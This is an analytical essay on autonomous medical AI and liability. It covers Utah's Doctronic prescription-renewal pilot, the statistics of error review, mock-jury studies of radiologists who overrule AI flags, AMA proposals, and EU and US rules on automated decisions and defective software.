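The state accepted part of this criticism. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the drug has since come off the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the related drug clopidogrel, it proposed that the chatbot ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and send the request to a doctor if the patient answers "yes" to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90 and have current laboratory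 results on file, so the system would only cover the gaps between appointments.

The office was less willing to make Doctronic consult patients' medical records. The prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a medical record also shows test results, new diagnoses and a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or to book a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

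It mainly argues that the chatbot should be compared with how patients get refills now. Clinics often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Without the chatbot, they may run out of medicine, which can be more dangerous than a renewal based on incomplete information.

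The point about the baseline is fair, but it doesn't quite justify the recommendation. Under the stricter option that the office rejected, a patient without a retrievable record could have had the free video appointment instead, so nobody would have gone without care. The office also concedes that long-term records are most useful for chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

### Who accepts liability

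Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the system to the same standard as a doctor. The state's agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

Doctronic's terms of service told patients that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which at $4 per renewal would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found these terms incompatible with a service that issues prescriptions. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

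The company now called Digital Diagnostics took a different approach with an earlier autonomous system, IDx-DR. It accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and insured itself accordingly. American regulators authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The system isn't a language model and has one narrow task. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes so that a primary care clinic can decide whether a patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the pictures.

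Another difference is that Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR before it went on sale. They tried it on 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics, with pass marks fixed in advance. It had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. It scored 87.2% and 90.7%. It still missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, but a clinic could know this before relying on it.

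Doctronic's main evidence before its launch was a study of 500 urgent care consultations, conducted by its own scientists. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorised the eye system, has not authorised any AI chatbot.

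### How much 250 reviews can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.2%, or up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

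| Reviewed renewals without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The 250 in the agreement is a number of patients, not renewals. If each patient makes one request and the system approves 72% of them, doctors will have checked only 180 approvals, and the upper bound on the serious error rate rises to 1.7%. If just ten of the patients take a blood thinner, even a perfect record would be almost no evidence that the system renews blood thinners safely. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, the true rate could be about 2.4% even after 250 reviews that found none.

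Somebody therefore has to decide what rate of serious errors is tolerable before the state can judge whether the system has passed. The rate for ordinary renewals would be a good standard. Independent doctors with access to full medical records could check a sample of renewals from Utah clinics alongside a sample from Doctronic, without knowing which were which. If the clinics made serious errors in 0.5% of cases, about 600 Doctronic renewals without a serious error would be enough to show that Doctronic was probably no worse. Completing phase two would provide more than 600 renewals for the drug list as a whole, but not for each drug.

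Given such evidence, sampling would be reasonable for drugs where a mistake does little harm, such as the hay fever tablets on the list. Blood thinners should stay under full review until the system has a long record with them. Random sampling is also poor at catching rare errors. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and 20 of them were seriously wrong, a 5% sample would miss all 20 about 36% of the time. Reviewers could catch more by checking more of the risky cases and following up patients who later went to hospital. The state could also decide in advance how many errors would bring back full review.

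However, if a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, Doctronic's current price of $4 buys only two minutes of it, so the company can hardly afford careful review of every case. Full review protects patients, but it also causes delays and limits access. An overcautious reviewer can leave a patient without medicine because of a missing test that would have changed nothing.

### Whether a doctor's review helps

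The Utah pilot treats doctors' review as the safe starting point. In *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the Khoslas challenged that assumption in August 2026. They argued that models working alone will soon beat doctors who work with models on five cognitive tasks. The argument needs three premises:

1. On these tasks, models are more accurate than doctors, or soon will be.
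2. A doctor who can overrule a more accurate model doesn't improve its answers and may make them worse.
3. Better models, or better ways of working with them, will not change this.

The diagnostic studies support the first premise for written cases but are weaker evidence about patients who walk into a clinic and may have nothing wrong with them. Nobody has yet measured whether the chatbot in Utah makes more errors than a typical clinic when renewing prescriptions.

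The trials with doctors found no synergy, which fits the second premise. But a doctor may still help when she has information that the model lacks. Someone who has treated a patient for ten years may know that he says he takes his tablets when he doesn't. A Doctronic reviewer who sees only the chatbot's conversation has no such advantage, so the review in Utah's phase one may be the kind that adds least.

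The third premise is a forecast and the least certain of the three. It is plausible because better models leave doctors fewer errors to correct, but doctors might also learn from practice and feedback when to intervene. Whether the premise holds will probably vary by task, depending on how much of the relevant information the model is given.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that the model should decide alone requires a fourth: that the more accurate answer is also better for the patient and nothing else about the decision matters. Most of the replies are about this fourth premise.

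Ranji replies that researchers should measure outcomes as well as process. The Kenyan trial supports this, because AI advice there clearly improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly improve patients' health. Nearly all of Utah's formal benchmarks measure process: agreement with doctors, successful transmission to the pharmacy, referral rates, speed and satisfaction. The state plans to look at health outcomes later. A convincing study would randomly assign patients to the chatbot or the usual route, then count the days they went without medicine and how often they needed hospital care. Serious harm from a renewal is presumably rare, so detecting a difference in hospital care would require a very large number of patients, but a difference in days without medicine should show up much sooner.

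Doctors' review should also be judged by its outcomes for patients. If a trial found that it made patients no safer, that would be an argument for removing it.

In October 2026, Parsons and Rodman raised a different objection, that a doctor weighs a patient's circumstances and is responsible for the result. For example, an elderly woman's blood pressure drug might work well but sometimes make her dizzy. If she lives alone and has fallen before, a slightly higher blood pressure might be the better choice. A chatbot can ask about falls, and may do so more reliably than a doctor in a hurry, so weighing circumstances doesn't by itself require a person. But she, or somebody she trusts, should have a say in how to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a broken hip.

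Responsibility for renewing a prescription is harder to transfer to an AI system than the task itself. A doctor who renews a drug can lose her licence for carelessness, and she may have to face the patient afterwards. Utah's waiver protects the named prescriber from professional discipline for relying on the system. Patients can still sue Doctronic and may receive compensation, but that is different from having a particular person who must explain the decision. The state could restore some of this accountability by making a named medical director at Doctronic answerable to the licensing board for the system's overall performance.

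John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded to the pilot by warning that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. The association also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The state's memo suggests that many clinics treat them as routine, though they shouldn't. A rule that a doctor must approve each renewal protects patients only if the doctor has the time and information to notice a problem. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. The institute's founder also co-founded the AI company Palantir, so both sides have interests, but those interests aren't evidence of whether a doctor's review works.

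Other critics accept part of the case for autonomy. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, provided the system first meets standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on the list low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She worries more that a company may change a system greatly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again, as she warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

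Utah has already begun expanding the experiment by allowing another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI, and the state's slides mention about 40 more proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs to its own list once it has shown that its system is safe.

### A licence for a model

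With so many applications, deciding each one by a separate agreement will become difficult. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that medical AI should need a licence, somewhat as doctors do. Their proposal covers the tests a system must pass, its scope of practice, its supervision, and the withdrawal of its licence. Emanuel also co-wrote the August essay, and the two positions are compatible. A model may not need a doctor working with it on every case if it can outperform supervised doctors, but patients still need somebody to check that it can.

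Doctronic's pilot already has a rough version of each element:

| Element | In the Utah pilot | What a licence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A company study of urgent care visits | An independent test on renewals, with a pass mark, before launch |
| Scope of practice | Renewals of about 190 drugs | A fresh test before the scope grows |
| Supervision | Doctors working with Doctronic review all cases, then a sample | Independent reviewers, with error limits for each stage |
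| Withdrawal | The state may end the agreement at any time, for any reason | Published error rates that trigger suspension |

Utah officials are considering a similar model, one of four on their slides. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it as it polices doctors. This would need more federal involvement than there is now, but the FDA has signalled that it will mostly leave such products alone.

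A chatbot's licence would have to differ from a doctor's, because a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, while a doctor who passes her exams will be much the same next month. The licence should therefore cover a particular version, and a substantial update should require retaking at least part of the test. Requiring a retest after every small correction would be a mistake, because it would discourage the company from fixing known faults.

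A faulty model could make the same mistake with every patient in the state, while a careless doctor endangers only her own. If she loses her licence, other doctors can take on her patients. Suspending the model would stop the mistake at once, but all of its users would have to renew their prescriptions elsewhere, possibly in the same week. If thousands of people without a regular doctor come to depend on such a service, the state will need a plan for them before it can credibly threaten to suspend it.

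## Liability for wrong decisions in mock trials and in law

Malpractice law lets a patient claim compensation from a doctor whose lack of reasonable care caused harm. Using a model makes reasonable care harder to define, partly because the model leaves a record. If a radiologist dismissed a correct warning from the model, the patient's lawyer can show that warning to the jury. American courts have few precedents for such cases, and most malpractice claims end in private settlements, so researchers have used mock juries to find out how people would judge these cases.

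### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In one scenario, the abnormality was a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, it was lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether a model had flagged the abnormality.

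*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when a radiologist missed an abnormality the model had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the model had missed it too. Bernstein adds that a radiologist who misses something a model found could be worse off than one who missed it without using a model.

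Jurors have some reason to make this distinction. A warning is a reason to look again, and a radiologist who ignores one may well have been careless. But a warning deserves less weight the more often the model raises false alarms, and fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them the model's error rate.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 head scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It flags 18 of those 20, along with 49 (5%) of the other 980. Most of its flags are false (49 of 67), so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be correct. But the patients whose false alarms she dismissed have no reason to sue, so a jury sees only a case in which the flag was right, and may conclude that she should have known about the bleed.

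The choice of error rate could also sway a jury. The patient's lawyer could truthfully say that the model catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags only 5% of scans without a bleed. The radiologist's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that 73% of its flags are false.

Radiologists who use such systems often complain about false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who had a tool for detecting brain bleeds. Only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Just two of the 65 trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Many radiologists are therefore inclined to overrule the tool, which is what the mock jurors punished most.

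### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the researchers tested whether the radiologist's way of working changes the verdict. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants each read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the model had flagged it, and found no bleed. In the other, she read it before and after seeing the model's result, and found no bleed either time.

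Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. Her conclusion was equally wrong in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. Participants apparently gave her credit for trying harder.

The experiment did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds. Second readings could easily become a routine that protects radiologists without helping patients. A second reading may still help because a radiologist who reads the scan first forms her opinion without the model's influence, but she may also defend that opinion when the model contradicts it. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the model misses the abnormality too.

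Both experiments are also simpler than a trial. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they vote, and they must decide both whether the doctor was careless and whether the mistake caused the injury. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors would lose in court. The differences between conditions are more informative, because participants read otherwise similar cases. These differences could also affect settlements, since lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

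Doctors appear to be safer from liability when they follow a model's advice than when they reject it. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI. *From Assistance to Autonomy* gives a more cautious summary of the mock-jury research, saying that jurors do not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that agrees with the usual standard of care. That summary does not cover doctors who follow unusual advice that turns out to be wrong.

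### The price of another scan

Bernstein worries that these attitudes will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Whether a doctor has a reason to do so depends on what she stands to lose, which can differ greatly from what the patient stands to lose.

Suppose a model flags a faint spot on a CT scan, and the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 0.3%. A follow-up scan would settle the question but cost $1,000, including the patient's anxiety and exposure to radiation. Finding a cancer now instead of later would be worth $200,000. The scan is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%, so this patient is better off without it.

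The radiologist's calculation is different. Ordering the scan takes two and a half minutes of her time, worth $10. If she dismisses the flag and the patient has cancer, there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit. Losing it would cost her $100,000 in higher insurance premiums, lost working time and damage to her reputation. If she has read the scan once, and real jurors behave like those in the second experiment, her expected loss from dismissing the flag is

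0.003 × 0.05 × 0.75 × $100,000 = $11.25

A second reading lowers the 0.75 to 0.53, and her expected loss to $7.95.

| Choice | Expected cost to the radiologist | Expected cost to the patient and insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Order another scan | $10.00 | $1,000 |
| Dismiss the flag after one reading | $11.25 | $600 |
| Dismiss the flag after two readings | $7.95 plus her time | $600 |

The radiologist saves $1.25 by ordering another scan, which leaves the patient and the insurer $400 worse off. Rereading the first one would be her cheapest choice only if it took less than about half a minute, or $2.05 of her time. Bettelheim also questions whether radiologists have time to double-check.

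Apart from the jurors' percentages, these numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. A radiologist who faced almost no risk of a lawsuit might order too few scans. But the conflict of interest doesn't depend on the exact figures, because she loses very little by ordering a needless scan and may lose a lot by missing a cancer. The conflict existed before hospitals used AI, and an AI flag makes it worse by giving the patient's lawyer evidence. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, describes the radiologist's position this way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

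Some pressure to take the model seriously could be useful. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave its predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved, so fear of a lawsuit might have moved some of them closer to the right answer. But that fear is a crude correction, because it pushes a radiologist to act on a flag whether or not the model is accurate, and patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan.

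### Blame for the person who seems in control

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that too much of the responsibility for AI errors shifts to doctors, because people see doctors as controlling how they use the technology. They cited research in which people consistently considered doctors more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the organisations that adopted it or the regulators.

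A doctor can go wrong by following a model's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice, and she often can't see how the model reached its answer. The researchers describe the resulting burden as "almost superhuman", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). They want health care organisations to take on more of it by giving doctors checklists for assessing AI advice, recording when the advice turned out to be right, and letting them practise on simulated patients. Recording outcomes looks the most useful, because a doctor who learns how earlier disagreements with the model turned out can better judge the next one. Checklists could backfire in court if a lawyer can point to an item left blank.

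A radiologist who uses a model has less control over the decision than she appears to have. She can overrule the model on one scan, but the hospital chose the model and decided how many scans she must read in an hour, and the developer chose how readily it flags a scan. Still, she is the only one of them who looks at the patient's scan, so the public has some reason to hold her responsible. The case for holding the hospital and developer responsible instead is strongest for errors that she had no realistic chance of noticing.

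In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, doctors and nurses mostly expected to remain responsible even as AI systems acted more independently. One doctor thought this would hold even if the system had made the decision, because the doctor would still have to face the patient.

Medical Protection, which defends British doctors against claims, warns that a doctor could become a "liability sink", the obvious person to sue when AI advice goes wrong. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains why English law makes this more likely. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but courts have held that software by itself is not a product under the relevant law. AI inside a smart fridge would probably count as a product, while a diagnostic program on a hospital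 computer would not. A patient harmed by such a program therefore has to show that somebody was negligent, and the doctor is usually the easiest person to identify.

A developer can also use a contract to leave the blame with the doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the software's developer liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause can accurately describe how a clinic works. But if a developer can avoid liability merely by writing that a human makes the final decision, it has a reason to require human approval even where nobody expects the human to catch mistakes.

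### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, published three documents on these questions in the autumn of 2026. The first, a non-binding governance framework of 13 October, deals with AI that takes over clinical tasks. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework bases each party's accountability on its authority and control, its knowledge of the risks and its ability to prevent harm.

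A brief on liability followed on 29 October. Under its proposal, developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses from legal claims.

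On 9 November, delegates of the American Medical Association adopted a policy calling for new state and federal laws. Doctors who used an AI product as intended would not be liable if it injured a patient, but an organisation that required its use could be. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. The policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

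Protecting the radiologist when she declines a recommendation would remove her reason to order the needless scan in the example. But unconditional protection would also cover a radiologist who closed every warning without looking at the scan. Together with protection for following the advice, it could leave her little legal reason to think carefully about the model's output. The October brief avoids this by keeping doctors liable for judgments they could meaningfully make.

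A law could combine the two ideas by protecting a doctor who looked again after the warning and recorded a medical reason for rejecting it. The mock jurors rewarded something close to this, and looking again and writing down the reason would take less time than defending a lawsuit. But if doctors pasted the same sentence into every file, the protection would again be nearly unconditional.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability to software companies and hospitals. Its proposals on insurance and disclosure are easier to support on neutral grounds. A patient gains nothing from a valid claim against a start-up that has no money, and a hospital can't monitor a product properly without knowing how often it fails.

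### European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has governed some automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, express their view and demand that a human intervene.

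A company could easily avoid these rights if it could have software produce a score and then call the score advice. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, an estimate of how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

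The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that people would lack protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it if it had made no decision.

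In the economists' terms, SCHUFA supplied a prediction and the bank supplied the judgment by deciding which scores were too low. Once the bank had set its threshold, the score settled nearly every application. The ruling therefore depends on what determines the result, not on the job title of whoever sends the letter. A bank employee who decides 1,000 applications and departs from the score twice may add very little to the decisions. How the ruling applies is less clear if she departs from the score in 10% of cases.

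An organisation that breaks the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The person affected can also claim compensation from the organisation, normally the lender or the credit agency, rather than from the employee who carried out the decision.

The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, is more specific about what human oversight requires. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, credit and courts. Developers must design them so that the people in charge can:

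- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Another article of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In most cases the Act requires only that somebody can step in, not that a human makes each decision. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

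The list describes well what an overseer needs, but it can't guarantee that she will improve the results. The doctors in the diagnosis trials could also disregard the model, and they still did no better than the model alone. An override button also doesn't help an overseer who has 20 seconds per case.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, which in the original Act included medical devices. Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems will face fines, but the fines won't go to the people harmed.

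### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if it was not careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Proving this is difficult with an opaque model, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out in its review of the legal literature. The directive makes it somewhat easier by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

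Two other provisions would matter in a case like the one in Alabama. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. It also can't reduce what it owes that person because someone else, such as a doctor who failed to notice the defect, contributed to the harm. The patient could still sue the doctor for negligence under national law, but the manufacturer could no longer avoid liability just because the doctor made the final decision.

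Under the directive, a wrong answer does not prove a defect, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect a diagnostic model to catch every cancer, so a court might have to ask whether it missed more cancers than its documentation suggested or than similar products miss. The directive covers injuries, including recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty credit score would have to rely on the GDPR or another law.

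### American state laws

In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. A person must take part in the decision and be free to reach a different conclusion from the software's output. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker would naturally bring a claim against the employer, who ended the contract and chose the software.

The difficult case is a manager who receives a list of 50 names from a program and approves it in two minutes. The manager has formally made the decision, but the program has determined the result, much as SCHUFA's score did. A rule against AI-only decisions protects workers only if somebody checks what the human added. An employer could show what the manager added by keeping a record of the evidence he read and the names he removed.

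Other states have made similar rules for health care. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that eight states enacted laws in 2026 to stop health insurers from relying only on automated systems to refuse or reduce coverage. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. California also required health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI tools. This protects a doctor whose employer wants her to follow the model, but a jury could still find her liable for not following it.

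The Cicero Institute, the think tank that defended Utah's pilot, takes the opposite approach. Nonalgorithmic describes its model bill, which would let states license a company to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. The AI would have to do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" to move from a provisional licence to a full one. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it, so the company would owe the duties that come with one. The company's medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's output. For companies in its trial programme, the bill would also cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering.

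Making the company liable makes sense when nobody supervises the system. The cap makes less sense, because a company most needs a reason to be careful when its product is new and barely tested. Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

The main rules divide the responsibilities as follows:

| Rule | Who must decide | Who must be able to override | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, if the effects are serious and no exception applies | A person at the organisation, when an affected person asks under the contract or consent exceptions | The organisation, in fines and compensation |
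| AI Act, Article 14 | No general rule | Trained people at the organisation using the system | Companies that break the rules, in fines |
| Product Liability Directive | No rule | No rule | The manufacturer of a defective product |
| California's law on firing | A person, at least in part | The person who takes part | The employer, if the dismissal is unlawful |

### Liability and the ability to prevent errors

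The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The AMA's criteria are similar. Applying them requires finding out how a tool failed, because different people could have prevented different failures.

For example, a developer updates a model that looks for brain bleeds, and the new version misses 40 bleeds a year that the old one would have caught. Two hundred hospitals use it. With invented costs, each party could do the following:

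| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Extra bleeds caught | Cost per bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the update on old scans before release | $50,000 | 36 | About $1,400 |
| 200 hospitals | Each audit a sample of scans | $1 million | 20 | $50,000 |
| Radiologists | Reread a million scans that the model cleared | $4 million | 32 | $125,000 |

The developer should pay for these misses. If the radiologists had to pay instead, the developer might never test an update before releasing it, which is the cheapest precaution. The radiologists can't run that test, so they could only reread a million scans or buy more insurance. The hospitals' audits would still help catch the four bleeds that the developer's test overlooks and problems that arise only locally.

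Most of the liability should shift to the hospital if it uses a model on children when the model's documentation recommends it only for adults. The developer could have blocked children's scans, but the hospital could have avoided the error by reading the documentation. An employer should also bear most of the liability if it gives radiologists too little time to examine the flagged scans, because only the employer can change the schedule. If whoever made the final decision were liable instead, the employer would save money on staff while the radiologists paid for the resulting errors.

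The user should be liable for an error that she could have noticed with ordinary care. A radiologist should be liable, for example, if she closes a warning without opening the scan, or if she accepts a report about a left lung when the scan shows that the patient has only the right one. She can prevent either mistake without understanding the model. If she looked carefully and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion, making her pay would mostly encourage her to order more scans.

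Several of the rules already follow this principle in part. The SCHUFA ruling puts duties on the agency that calculated the score and can explain it. The Product Liability Directive makes developers pay for defects that users can't fix. The Alabama outcome fits less well, because the licence settled who was responsible without anyone having to ask who could have prevented the death.

Patients usually can't find out which kind of error harmed them, so requiring them to sue the right party first would leave many without compensation. A better arrangement would let the patient claim the full amount from either the hospital or the developer, and let the two divide the cost afterwards, since they have the contracts, software records and insurance. The hospital would need to record the model's version, its output and what the radiologist saw before she decided. Without these records, even experts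 may be unable to tell whether a faulty update or a careless reading caused the error.
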